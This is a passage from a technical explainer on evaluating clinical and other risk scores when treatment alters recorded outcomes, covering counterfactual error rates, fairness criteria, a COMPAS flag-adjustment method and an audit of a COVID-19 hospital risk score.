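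Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found little effect on treatment decisions, probably largely because only about one in seven people in their data started a statin, a far smaller share than in MESA. Their performance figures cannot show which model better predicts untreated risk, because they tested the standard model against recorded outcomes and the statin-naive model against reconstructed untreated outcomes.

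A similar question arises for two risk equations used in the United States, the Pooled Cohort Equation (PCE) and PREVENT, a newer model meant to improve on it. Doctors use PREVENT to estimate risk without treatment, although its developers did not fully account for statins that people started during follow-up. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compared the two equations in people with different statin use. According to Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT*, the PCE overestimates risk overall but is closer to the true baseline risk in untreated people. The PCE may therefore predict untreated risk better even if it fits recorded outcomes less well. But people who go without statins tend to be healthier than those who start them, so the equation that is better for untreated people may not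 be better for everyone.

### Using both arms of a randomised trial

A randomised trial removes most doubts about confounding. An evaluator can calculate a model's error rates or AUC from the control arm without correction, but this wastes the data from the treated arm.

In the University of Michigan's trial of check-in calls, using only the control arm would discard 876 of the 1,518 patients and 152 of the 276 readmissions. Chen and colleagues studied how to use the treated arm as well.

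The simplest method is to average the AUCs of the two arms, weighted by arm size, but the AUC in the treated arm measures how well the model predicts outcomes under treatment. Suppose the invented hospital randomly treats half of its 1,000 patients, and the treatment prevents 80% of events in severe cases and none in mild ones.

| | AUC, control arm | AUC, treated arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
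| Original score | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Rival score | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The rival model predicts untreated outcomes better, but the original model scores better on average. The rival scores badly in the treated arm because it flags exactly the patients whom the treatment helps.

Chen and colleagues worked out the size of this bias. Let r0 and r1 be the event rates in the control and treated arms, and π the share of patients treated. Each patient has a treatment effect, which is the risk with treatment minus the risk without it, and a rank under the model, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let C be the covariance between effect and rank. It is negative if the treatment helps high-ranked patients most. Their result can then be written as

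average AUC = 0.5 + k × (true AUC − 0.5) + b × C

where

k = 1 − π + π × r0(1 − r0) / [r1(1 − r1)]

b = π / [r1(1 − r1)]

Both k and b are positive and are the same for every model tested in the trial. Subtracting one model's equation from another's gives

gap in average AUC = k × (gap in true AUC) + b × (C1 − C2)

Suppose model 1 has the higher average. It is the wrong choice exactly when its lead is smaller than b × (C1 − C2). (The theorem as printed in the paper gives a different condition, which contradicts its own proof. The one here follows from the proof.)

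In the example, b is about 6.0, and C is −0.029 for the original score and −0.045 for the rival. The original's lead of 0.051 is smaller than b times the difference in C (6.0 × 0.016 = 0.096), so the original is the wrong choice. If the model with the higher average has an equal or lower C, choosing by the average gives the right model, apart from chance error.

To remove the bias, Chen and colleagues reweight the treated arm so that it resembles an untreated one. Their method works as follows:

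1. Fit a model of untreated risk to the control arm and apply it to the treated patients. Each treated patient counts partly as an event and partly as a non-event, in proportion to the predicted risk. Calculate the AUC from these.
2. Separately, start from the treated patients' recorded outcomes and use an estimate of each patient's treatment effect to add back the events that treatment prevented. Calculate the AUC again.
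3. Average these two AUCs, then combine the result with the control arm's AUC in proportion to the size of the arms.

In the invented trial, the treated arm contains 100 severe, flagged patients. The first step gives them an untreated risk of 60%, or 60 events. The second step adds the 48 events that treatment prevented to the 12 recorded, which also makes 60. With real data the two estimates would differ, and averaging them reduces the random error.

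The first test of the method used simulated trials of 200 patients and 65 models of varying quality. With good estimates of untreated risk and treatment effects, reweighting gave more accurate AUCs than either using the control arm alone or simple averaging. With poor estimates, it was still more accurate than the control arm for most models, but it was more accurate than averaging only for models with a true AUC of about 0.7 or more. The simulated estimates were the true values plus random noise, so they lacked the consistent error in one direction that estimates from real models often have.

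The second test used 15,806 laboratory records from patients with urinary tract infections. The laboratory had tested the bacteria for resistance to several antibiotics, so the researchers could treat resistance to one drug as Y^0 and resistance to another as Y^1. They randomly hid one of the two results for each patient to imitate a trial, where only one outcome per patient is observed. Reweighting ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control arm alone in simulated trials of up to 1,000 patients, but its advantage shrank as the trials grew.

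Simple averaging ranked these models less accurately than the control arm alone did, although it had improved the ranking in the simulated data. The average treatment effect was 8.6 percentage points, similar to many of the simulations, so its size does not explain the difference. Many more pairs of models met the condition for a wrong choice than in the simulations. Y^0 is known for everyone in this test, which is a great advantage. But resistance to two different drugs is not much like one illness with and without treatment, so it is unclear how often averaging would fail for an ordinary preventive treatment.

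In the trial of check-in calls, reweighting cut the number of participants needed to detect the newer model's advantage from just over 1,000 (including 423 controls) to 200. With averaging, the number was close to 500.

The gain from reweighting is too large for the additional data to explain. Even if Y^0 were known for every participant, the standard test would still need about 423 people, the number of known untreated outcomes it used. Reweighting needed fewer than half as many, so the rest of the gain must come from its models, which replace yes-or-no outcomes with less variable predicted risks. If the significance test does not fully allow for errors in those models, the method will seem more powerful than it is. High statistical power also does not show that a method is unbiased, since averaging is biased but needed only about half as many participants as the control arm alone.

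## Comparing error rates between patient groups

A hospital may want to know whether a score works as well for women as for men, or for one ethnic group as for another. Treatment can distort this comparison even when nothing is wrong with the score. Suppose the invented hospital's 1,000 patients are men, and it also sees 1,000 women with the same mix of severe and mild disease, the same untreated risks and the same flags. The doctors treat 250 of the men, as before, and none of the women.

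| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Events without treatment | 220 | 220 |
| Recorded events | 120 | 220 |
| Observed FNR | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| Observed FPR | 26.6% | 19.2% |
| cFNR | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| cFPR | 19.2% | 19.2% |

The score works equally well for both sexes. Measured against recorded outcomes, it makes more errors of both kinds in men, but the whole difference comes from the 100 events that treatment prevented in men.

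The women's figures would be the same if 250 of them had received a treatment that works only in men, so this can happen even when doctors don't neglect women. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school that assigns a tutor to pupils regardless of sex, but the tutor can help only boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher observed FPR for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with the tutor's help.

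### Counterfactual equalized odds

A score satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if its cFPR and cFNR are the same in every group compared. In symbols,

S ⊥ A, given Y^0

so among patients with the same untreated outcome, the chance of a flag does not depend on the group. The ordinary version, called equalized odds, has the recorded outcome Y in place of Y^0. The invented score satisfies the counterfactual version exactly and fails the ordinary one.

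Real scores almost never have identical error rates in two groups, so Mishler and colleagues also define an approximate version with a tolerance for each rate:

|cFPR(men) − cFPR(women)| ≤ ε⁺

|cFNR(men) − cFNR(women)| ≤ ε⁻

If both tolerances are 0.05, each error rate may differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. A hospital that worries mainly about missed patients could set ε⁻ to zero and ε⁺ to 1, which allows any difference in false alarm rates.

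They chose error rates over other measures of fairness because they want patients who would come to harm without treatment to be equally likely to receive it, whatever their group. They want the same for patients who would not come to harm. Counterfactual equalized odds guarantees this if doctors base their decisions only on the flag and on other information that, among patients with the same Y^0, is unrelated to both the flag and the group.

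That requirement is hard for doctors to meet because they can see whom they are treating. In the invented hospital, the score satisfies the condition perfectly, but doctors treat 125 of the 220 men who would have the event without treatment and none of the 220 women who would.

### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Much of the research on fairness uses "counterfactual" for a different question, namely what the model would have predicted if the same person had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), call a prediction fair if its distribution would stay the same. For a flag, the condition is

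P(S_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(S_a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

where S_a′ is the flag the person would have received as a member of group a′. To calculate it, a researcher needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. The researcher uses the person's records to infer background factors that nobody measured, changes the group in the model, lets everything that depends on the group change too, and then recalculates the prediction.

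One example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges this group, even though its formula doesn't include ethnicity. In a simple linear version of the example, adding ethnicity to the formula makes it fair, because the formula can then separate aggressive driving from a preference for red cars.

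This approach is attractive mainly because it can deal with injustice in the outcomes themselves. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, more residents there will have arrest records, and a model with equal error rates for predicting arrests would reproduce the effects of the patrols. Kusner and colleagues would instead base predictions on factors that group membership does not influence.

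Assessing people as if they had always belonged to another group can be the wrong way to make treatment decisions. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she were assessed as if she had always been a boy, she might not get a tutor, even though she needs one because of discrimination. Similarly, a woman whose heart disease is advanced because doctors dismissed her symptoms for years needs treatment for the disease she has.

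Mishler and colleagues point out that such criteria usually rule out most of the information used in a risk assessment, such as a person's history, because group membership may have affected it. They note that scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to ask what would have happened if someone had been of another race. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, add that researchers often cannot establish the causal model, or cannot calculate the required effects from the data even when they have one.

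The criterion can also force equal rates of positive decisions across groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in a model of university admissions with no hidden confounders, any process that satisfies the criterion admits the same proportion of men and women. A clinical score under a similar constraint would flag equal proportions of two patient groups even if one group had twice the risk without treatment.

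*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses the term "counterfactual error rates" in a different sense. It divides the gap between two groups' observed error rates into three parts. The direct part comes from the model's use of the group itself, the indirect part from characteristics that the group affects, and the "spurious" part from characteristics that are only associated with it. In COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, a defendant's race would contribute to the direct part, prior convictions to the indirect part, and age to the spurious part.

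They want this breakdown partly because American courts require evidence of what caused a disparity. The size of the gap does not show what caused it, and reducing the gap can make direct discrimination worse. In one of their experiments, halving the gap in false positive rates from 0.48 to 0.24 raised the direct part from 0.38 to 0.62. When they constrained all three parts instead, the overall gap was the same but the direct part fell to 0.19, and accuracy dropped only from 90.4% to 90.1%.

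Zhang and Bareinboim calculate error rates from the recorded outcome, without accounting for treatment. Applied to the invented hospital's records, their method would split a 13-point gap in false negative rates into components, even though the gap exists only because doctors treated the men. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) mentions counterfactual equalized odds alongside measures that change a person's group, so it is worth checking which kind a paper uses.

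### When equal observed rates are enough

Many methods exist for equalizing observed error rates. Whether they also equalize the counterfactual rates depends on how treatment affected each group. Suppose, as before, that treatment prevents m events, that a share f of them belong to flagged patients, and that N1 patients have Y^0 = 1 and N0 have Y^0 = 0. The earlier formulas for the observed rates can then be rearranged as

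cFNR = FNR + (m / N1) × (1 − f − FNR)

cFPR = FPR − (m / N0) × (f − FPR)

If two groups have the same observed error rates, their counterfactual error rates match only if the terms after FNR and FPR also match. This balance condition holds if the groups have the same untreated event rate, treatment prevented the same share of events in each, and the score flagged the same share of rescued patients in each. If treatment prevented events and any of these three quantities differs between the groups, the condition usually holds only if the differences cancel.

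Coston and colleagues prove a general version that also covers treatments that sometimes cause the event. They list a set of circumstances that would be enough to satisfy it:

- The groups have the same event rate, both as recorded and without treatment.
- Among patients with the same flag and the same untreated outcome, doctors treat each group equally often.
- The groups have the same joint distribution of flags, treatment and outcomes under treatment.

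The second item fails if doctors favour one group among equally sick patients, and the third fails if treatment leaves one group at higher risk than the other. The balance condition could then hold only by numerical coincidence. The proof does not assume ignorability, so recording more confounders would not solve the problem.

In the invented hospital, someone who trusted the observed error rates might try to make the women's match the men's by removing 27% of the women's flags at random and flagging 15% of the unflagged women. The observed rates would then be 45.0% and 26.6% for both sexes. But nobody treated the women, so their observed rates are also their counterfactual rates. The score would miss 99 of the 220 women who need treatment, up from 70, while still missing 70 of the 220 men.

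Coston and colleagues found the same pattern in the simulated data they used to compare models. The two groups had the same untreated risks and the treatment worked equally well in both, but 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. The researchers adjusted the scores from a model of untreated risk with a standard method for equalizing observed error rates. To measure errors, they averaged the scores instead of counting flags, so a case with Y^0 = 1 and a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a false negative.

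| | Before: 71% treated | Before: 40% treated | After: 71% treated | After: 40% treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed FNR | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Observed FPR | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| cFNR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| cFPR | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment removed a gap of 0.02 in the observed FNR but created gaps of 0.06 in the cFNR and 0.04 in the cFPR. Both new gaps put the less-treated group at a disadvantage. The adjustment also made the model miss more cases in both groups.

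The treatment in this simulation removed 90% of a case's risk, far more than most medical treatments do. When Coston and colleagues made treatment less unequal between the groups, both gaps were 0.03. When they made it remove 70% of the risk instead, both were 0.01. The damage from equalizing the wrong rates may therefore be small for a drug such as a statin, which lowers risk by about a quarter. The researchers did not run the experiment on their child-welfare data, where the error rates for different races were already similar.

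### How equal observed rates can redirect help

Mishler and colleagues show what could happen if people acted on such a score. In their example, a school district wants to predict which pupils will fail without a tutor. Some pupils already have tutors, including 60% of the minority pupils who need one and 40% of the majority pupils who need one. The model has the same observed error rates in both groups, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%.

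Let q be the share of pupils in need who already have a tutor, and e the share of these whom tutoring saves from failing. A fraction q × e of the pupils in need therefore pass. The example assumes that the model's flags depend only on the recorded result, so it flags 10% of these pupils and 80% of those who fail. The counterfactual true positive rate, which is the share of pupils in need whom the model flags, is

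cTPR = 0.8 × (1 − q × e) + 0.1 × q × e = 0.8 − 0.7 × q × e

If tutoring always works, e is 1, and the cTPR is 0.8 − 0.42 = 0.38 for minority pupils and 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52 for majority pupils. The model is worse at identifying minority pupils who need help because more of them were already getting it.

If the district gives tutors to exactly the pupils the model flags, the share of pupils in need who have a tutor falls from 60% to 38% in the minority group and rises from 40% to 52% in the majority group. Minority pupils lose out whenever tutoring prevents failure in more than about 48% of those who would otherwise fail.

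The size of this effect depends on how often the model flags people who were rescued by the intervention. The tutoring example assumes that the model flags rescued pupils no more often than pupils who never needed help. In the invented hospital, the score had flagged 84% of the patients whom treatment rescued, because it detects severe disease whether or not treatment later works. Clinical scores will often behave more like the hospital score, since many of their inputs date from before treatment. The tutoring example fits best when a model has learned from treated patients' records that similar patients do well, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

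### Changing flags at random

If a score's counterfactual error rates differ between groups, the hospital can build a new score or adjust the old one's output. Mishler and colleagues chose to adjust the output, because many risk tools are commercial products that users cannot alter. Their method randomly changes some of the flags, with probabilities that depend on the patient's group and original flag.

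With two groups, there are four probabilities to choose. Let θ(a,1) be the chance that a flagged patient in group a keeps the flag, and θ(a,0) the chance that an unflagged patient gains one. The new rates in group a are

new cFPR = θ(a,1) × cFPR + θ(a,0) × (1 − cFPR)

new cFNR = (1 − θ(a,1)) × (1 − cFNR) + (1 − θ(a,0)) × cFNR

The evaluator estimates the original rates with the doubly robust method, chooses the two tolerances and decides how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm. The evaluator then finds the four probabilities that minimize the total weighted error while keeping the groups' rates within the tolerances. Because the weighted error and the rates are all linear in the four probabilities, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The covariates X are needed only for the estimation, so once the probabilities are set, the hospital needs only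 each patient's group and original flag.

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. "Treatment" meant staying in jail for more than three days after arrest, and the outcome was reoffending within two years. They weighted both kinds of error equally and set both tolerances at 0.05.

| | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
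|---|---|---|---|---|
| cFPR | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| cFNR | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The gap in the cFPR shrank from 19 points to 3, and the gap in the cFNR from 23 points to 5. The paper appears to have swapped its rows for these gaps, so the figures here come from the group rates. The method changed 9% of Black defendants' high-risk flags to low-risk and 23% of white defendants' low-risk flags to high-risk. The estimated share of wrong flags rose from 36% to 39%. Removing the gaps would have raised it to about 40% and changed almost 20% of all flags.

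Neither group's flags became better at separating those who would reoffend from those who would not, though the loss of accuracy looks modest. After the change, Black defendants had fewer false positives and more false negatives, and the reverse was true for white defendants. Random changes add no information, so they can only exchange one kind of error for another or increase both. In a simulation that started from the best possible predictor, with gaps of 0.23 and 0.40, removing the gaps completely raised the share of wrong predictions from 24% to 34%.

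Random changes are also hard to justify to an individual patient. Two patients of the same sex with identical records could receive different flags, and a doctor would have no medical reason to give the one whose flag was removed. The method has to use group membership explicitly, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race.

The method works particularly badly when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as is common in medicine. On the child-welfare data, it flagged almost nobody once false positives counted more than 1.5 times as much as false negatives, and everybody once false negatives counted more than twice as much as false positives. A score that flags everybody is useless, even though it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds with a cFNR of 0% and a cFPR of 100% in every group.

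The invented hospital would have the same problem. If a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 8%. Unflagged patients have an average risk of 10%, so the program would flag all of them, including the 600 mild cases whose risk is only 5%. It cannot distinguish the mild cases from the severe ones because its only input is the flag. Mishler and colleagues say it is better to build the fairness constraints into the model from the start where no tool exists yet.

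### Equal error rates or equal calibration

A hospital might also want a flag to mean the same thing in every group, so that flagged men and flagged women have the same untreated risk. This is a form of equal calibration, and it generally conflicts with equal error rates. The conflict is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of Y^0 = 1 among flagged patients = odds in the whole group × (1 − cFNR) / cFPR

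odds of Y^0 = 1 among unflagged patients = odds in the whole group × cFNR / (1 − cFPR)

If two groups have the same cFNR and cFPR, the last factor in each line is the same for both. The odds among flagged patients can then be equal only if the odds in the whole groups are equal. (The exception is a perfect score, whose error rates are both zero.)

Suppose a second group has an untreated event rate of 44%, twice the invented hospital's 22%, and that the score has a cFNR of 31.8% and a cFPR of 19.2% in both groups. Flagged patients then have an average risk of 50% in the first group and 74% in the second. Unflagged patients have an average risk of 10% in the first group and 24% in the second. A doctor who took "not flagged" to mean a risk of 10% would be assuming less than half the average risk of unflagged patients in the second group.

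In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) give an example of two patient groups with event rates of 20% and 30%. For a positive test to mean the same risk in both groups, and for a negative test to do so too, the false positive rate must be 20% in the first group and about 39% in the second.

The conflict can still arise when Y^0 replaces Y, as Mishler and colleagues note, but it then depends on the groups' event rates without treatment. In the hospital with men and women, the recorded event rates are 12% and 22%, so no imperfect score could satisfy both conditions on the recorded outcomes. Without treatment both rates are 22%, and the invented score satisfies both conditions. Treatment can also hide a conflict by making two groups' recorded event rates equal when their untreated risks differ.

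Kusner and colleagues see the conflict as a reason to change the target. If group membership affects the outcome, they would predict only the part it does not affect, which would make the two conditions compatible. A clinical score built this way would leave out some of the risk that patients face.

Error rates can also differ between groups when a score flags equally ill patients at the same rate. Suppose 510 of 1,000 women have severe disease, compared with 300 of 1,000 men, and that at each level of severity the score flags the same proportion of women and men, and their untreated risks are the same. The women's cFNR is then 89 out of 314, or 28.3%, and their cFPR is 185 out of 686, or 27.0%, compared with 31.8% and 19.2% for the men. The score has more false alarms among women only because more of them are severely ill. Comparing women and men of the same severity would show this, if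 the groups are large enough.

Which condition matters more depends on what the flag leads to. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions in which the patient wants an accurate prediction from "polar" decisions, in which the patient always benefits from a high rating or always benefits from a low one. Someone deciding whether to take a statin wants to know their real risk, and gains nothing from a false alarm that makes the error rates equal. For this kind of decision, Paulus and Kent consider bias in the data or the model more relevant than fairness criteria. When a hospital has too few intensive care beds, however, patients compete for a high rating. A higher cFNR in one group then means that a larger share of its members who would come to harm without a bed are passed over.

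## Auditing a hospital's COVID-19 model

The most detailed clinical use of counterfactual error rates is Wastvedt and colleagues' evaluation of a COVID-19 risk score. A health system in the American Midwest used the score to help decide which patients to move to hospitals it had set aside for COVID-19. The model predicts severe disease, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. It was trained on 1,469 adults who had tested positive, and the evaluation covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021.

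| Element | Choice in the audit |
|---|---|
| Flag (S) | A score above 0.15, which flags about a fifth of patients |
| Treatment (D) | Transfer to a COVID-19 hospital |
| Outcome (Y) | Readmission or death within 30 days |
| Groups (A) | Age (54 and under, 55 and over) crossed with race (white, Black, other), making six groups |
| Covariates (X) | Other illnesses, medicines taken at home, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs |

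They estimated each group's cFPR and cFNR by weighting the untreated patients.

Crossing age with race matters because an evaluator who looks at one characteristic at a time can miss a problem in a small group. In one of the paper's simulations, the smallest of four groups has 4% of the population and the others have 32% each. If the cFNR in the smallest group rises by 36 percentage points, the rate for everyone who shares one of its two characteristics rises by only 4 points, because the smallest group makes up a ninth of that larger group.

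### Summarising 15 differences

Six groups make 15 pairs, and each pair has a difference in cFNR and a difference in cFPR. For each error rate, Wastvedt and colleagues take the absolute values of the 15 differences and summarise them by their average, maximum and variance. The table shows these summaries for three invented patterns of cFNR.

| cFNR in the six groups | Average | Maximum | Variance |
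|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in the three younger groups, 20% in the three older ones | 18 points | 30 points | 0.023 |
| 50% in one group, 20% in the other five | 10 points | 30 points | 0.021 |
| Evenly spaced from 20% to 50% | 14 points | 30 points | 0.006 |

The average falls when only one group is affected, so the maximum is also useful. The variance is low when the groups are evenly spaced and higher when there is a sharp break between them.

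All three summaries tend to be too high in small samples, because chance differences in opposite directions cannot cancel once their signs are removed. If two groups each have a cFNR of 30% and 50 observed events, their estimated rates will differ by about 7 percentage points on average.

### The u-value

To allow for chance, Wastvedt and colleagues shuffle the group labels among the patients many times, leaving everything else in the data alone. After shuffling, the labels have nothing to do with the errors, so any remaining differences are due to chance. The evaluator also chooses a tolerance, δ, which was 0.1 in the audit. The unfairness value, or u-value, is

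u = share of shuffles in which (actual summary − shuffled summary) > δ

If the actual average difference is 18 points, a shuffle counts towards u when its own average difference is below 8 points. If 900 of 1,000 shuffles meet this condition, u is 0.9. A high u indicates unfairness, and a u low enough to be statistically significant rejects the hypothesis that unfairness exceeds the tolerance.

The test only partly achieves its aim of putting the burden of proof on the model, so that nobody can call a model fair merely because a small study found nothing. None of the summaries can be negative, so an actual value of 0.1 or less can never exceed a shuffled value by more than 0.1. The u-value is then exactly zero, however few patients there are, which makes low u-values less trustworthy than high ones. For example, suppose two groups have true cFNRs of 20% and 35%, and the evaluator sees 50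 events in each. The true gap is above the tolerance, but the estimated gap will be 10 points or less in more than a quarter of samples, and the model will pass each time.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near zero

The evaluator also needs confidence intervals for the summaries. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the patients, so its samples vary around the original estimate rather than the true value. If two groups have the same cFNR but their estimated rates differ by 4 percentage points by chance, the new samples vary around a gap of 4 points instead of zero. This shift does no harm for most statistics, but it is a problem for an absolute difference whose true value is zero, because an absolute difference can only go up from there. More data does not help, because the chance gap and the variation between the new samples shrink at the same rate.

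Wastvedt and colleagues use a rescaled bootstrap, which draws samples smaller than the original data. Estimates from smaller samples vary more, so the leftover gap matters less. If the data contain n patients and each new sample has m, the standard error is the standard deviation across the new samples multiplied by √(m/n). In the audit, m was n^0.85, or about 1,030 patients, which makes the multiplier 0.54. If a summary has a standard deviation of 10 points across the smaller samples, its standard error is 5.4 points.

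This only partly solves the problem, because a typical gap due to chance is still about half as large as the variation between the smaller samples. Much smaller samples would work better but would leave some groups almost empty. In simulations with little unfairness and few patients, only the bootstrap t-interval, one of three ways of building an interval from these samples, came close to the intended 90% coverage.

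### Findings by age and race

The average and maximum summaries both had large u-values, indicating unfairness. Most of the unfairness came from differences between younger and older patients. The rates also differed by race within each age group, but some of these estimates were very imprecise, especially for younger patients in the "other" category. There were too few cases among younger Black patients to calculate an interval for the cFNR.

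The variance summary had a low u-value, which Wastvedt and colleagues interpreted as a lack of unfairness on this measure. This result means little because a tolerance of 0.1 is far too generous for a variance. With six groups, the variance cannot reach 0.1 unless at least one pair of groups differs by more than 60 points. The 60-point figure follows from the paper's definition of the variance; the paper's formula for estimating it has a smaller divisor, which would lower the figure to about 37 points. In the first pattern in the table above, the score misses half of younger patients and a fifth of older ones, yet the variance is 0.023, well within the tolerance.

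An earlier evaluation of what appears to be the same model did not cover age. *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm* (Lupei, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a logistic regression with the same number of training patients and the same definition of severe disease. At the 0.15 cutoff, it had an FNR of 34% and an FPR of 23% against the recorded outcomes of 2,174 emergency patients. The paper reports no significant differences in AUC by sex or race. This is hard to believe for race, because the intervals for white patients (AUC 0.82, 0.78 to 0.86) and Asian patients (AUC 0.94, 0.90 to 0.99) do not overlap.

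In that model, each year of age multiplies the odds of severe disease by 1.03, so a 70-year-old has about 2.4 times the odds of an otherwise identical 40-year-old. With the same cutoff for all ages, we would expect the score to miss more of the younger patients who come to harm and to raise more false alarms among older patients.

As in the earlier comparison of women and men, such gaps do not require any error in the score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 younger patients have a risk of 30%, as do 500 of 1,000 older patients, and everyone else has a risk of 5%. A perfectly accurate score with a cutoff of 15% then has these error rates:

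| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| cFNR | 45 / 75 = 60.0% | 25 / 175 = 14.3% |
| cFPR | 70 / 925 = 7.6% | 350 / 825 = 42.4% |

The auditors would call this score unfair. Pfohl et al. (2025), in *Understanding Challenges to the Interpretation of Disaggregated Evaluations of Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend that evaluators who compare subgroups state their causal assumptions and control for differences between the groups. Here, an evaluator could check whether younger and older patients with the same score have the same risk without treatment. If they do, retraining the model would not remove the age gap.

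### Smaller racial and ethnic groups

The "other" category combined Asian and American Indian patients, although the model may work quite differently for the two groups. In their follow-up paper on small groups, Wastvedt and colleagues evaluated the model in 3,649 patients, divided into five groups: white (74.1%), Black (13.9%), Hispanic or Latino (6.3%), Asian (4.2%) and American Indian or Alaska Native (1.5%, or about 55 people).

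The weighted cFNR for a group uses only its untreated patients who had the event, and there may be hardly any. Only 11 of the roughly 500 Black patients were recorded as false negatives. The new method begins by rewriting the rate:

cFNR in group a = overall cFNR × P(A=a | Y^0=1, S=0) / P(A=a | Y^0=1)

The fraction is the group's share of the missed patients divided by its share of all patients who would come to harm without treatment. In the invented hospital, the score misses 70 of 220 such patients (31.8%). If a group accounts for 7 of the 70 (10%) and 11 of the 220 (5%), its cFNR is 31.8% × 10% / 5% = 63.6%, or 7 out of 11.

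The gain in precision comes from estimating the two shares with models fitted to patients from every group, since rewriting the rate adds no information by itself. One model predicts untreated risk from the covariates, and another predicts which group a patient belongs to.

Using one risk model for everybody requires an extra assumption:

Y^0 ⊥ A, given X

The new method assumes that patients with the same recorded information have the same untreated risk, whatever their group. This is awkward in a fairness audit because it rules out one reason a score might miss more people in some groups. Suppose the invented hospital sees another 100 patients, all from a minority group, with the usual mix of severity and flags. Because of a factor missing from the records, 15% of the mild, unflagged patients in this group would have the event without treatment, instead of 5%. The group's true cFNR is 13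 out of 28, or 46%, but the new method would estimate it at about 33%, the same as for the whole hospital. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that broke the assumption, but an evaluator still has to consider what the records leave out.

The model of group membership needs neither outcomes nor risk scores, so researchers can also fit it to patients outside the evaluation. Wastvedt and colleagues had 8,449 such patients from the same health system. They combined the predictions as

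combined probability = α × outside model + (1 − α) × inside model

and chose the α that best predicted the group membership of the patients in the evaluation. It came out at 0.004, so the outside patients contributed almost nothing. They were a different population, 11.2% Asian and 59.2% white, and their records lacked some of the covariates. If the researchers tested the inside model on the same patients they had fitted it to, that would also have pushed α towards zero.

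The new method estimated the cFNR much more precisely for Black patients and slightly more precisely for white patients. For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the old method gave a cFNR of 100% with no interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. For Asian and Hispanic patients, the two methods gave substantially different estimates, and each group had fewer than ten recorded false negatives.

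If such a group's cFNR is 30%, an evaluator using simple counts needs roughly 80 members who had the event to estimate it to within 10 points either way. If one patient in five has the event, the group must have about 400 members. A group that makes up 1.5% of patients reaches that size only when the whole evaluation covers about 27,000 people, and weighting raises the number further. *Size-Adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara et al., 2025) offers Bayesian intervals that are calibrated for groups of any size. The method works with counts, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to weighted patients, and it cannot make up for missing data.

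### Testing the audit's choices

In this audit, "untreated" means not transferred to a COVID-19 hospital. Untreated patients still received ordinary care, and they could include both people on a general ward and people sent home from the emergency department. A patient has Y^0 = 1 if they would be readmitted or die within 30 days without a transfer. The cFNR therefore measures how often the score misses patients who would do badly without a transfer, not without any care.

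Transfer to a dedicated COVID-19 hospital probably had a moderate effect. In *Comparison of Outcomes and Process of Care for Patients Treated at Hospitals*, Bergman, Usher and colleagues studied M Health Fairview, a Minnesota health system that is probably the one in the audit. According to CIDRAP's *COVID-only Minnesota hospitals had lower death rates*, 11.6% of patients died at its two dedicated hospitals, compared with 8.0% at its other hospitals. But after adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 22% to 25% lower at the dedicated hospitals. The dedicated hospitals therefore took sicker patients, who seem to have benefited from being there.

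If the invented hospital's treatment prevented 20% of events instead of 80%, its observed FNR would be 33.8% and its observed FPR 21.2%, only about 2 points above the true counterfactual rates. Correcting for such a weak treatment can make the estimates less accurate if the records omit an important confounder. When the evaluator in the earlier example could not adjust for severity, the estimated cFNR was 28.5%, which is 3.3 points below the true 31.8%. The COVID-19 audit would be easier to judge if it had also reported the observed error rates for its six groups.

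There are plausible confounders. A doctor may have transferred a patient who looked worse than the measurements suggested, or kept a dying patient close to family. A shortage of beds would cause less bias, since it affects who is transferred but has little to do with how ill they are. The timing of the covariates is another concern, because they include laboratory results and vital signs from the 48 hours after patients arrived. For patients transferred within that time, some of these measurements may already show the transfer's effects.

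A bigger problem is that the model predicts severe disease, but the audit scored it on readmission or death. A flagged patient who spends two weeks on a ventilator, recovers and stays out of hospital counts as a false alarm. This could be common. Of the 434 emergency patients with the highest scores in the study by Lupei and colleagues, 144 became severely ill and 65 died, so 79 survived severe illness. The mismatch may also distort the comparison by age, because younger people are more likely to survive intensive care. The audit's cFPR is therefore a false alarm rate for readmission or death rather than for severe disease.

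The 19 patients who were excluded because they were very likely to be transferred are too few to change the overall rates much. Excluding them could noticeably change the rates for a small group, but the paper does not report which groups they came from.

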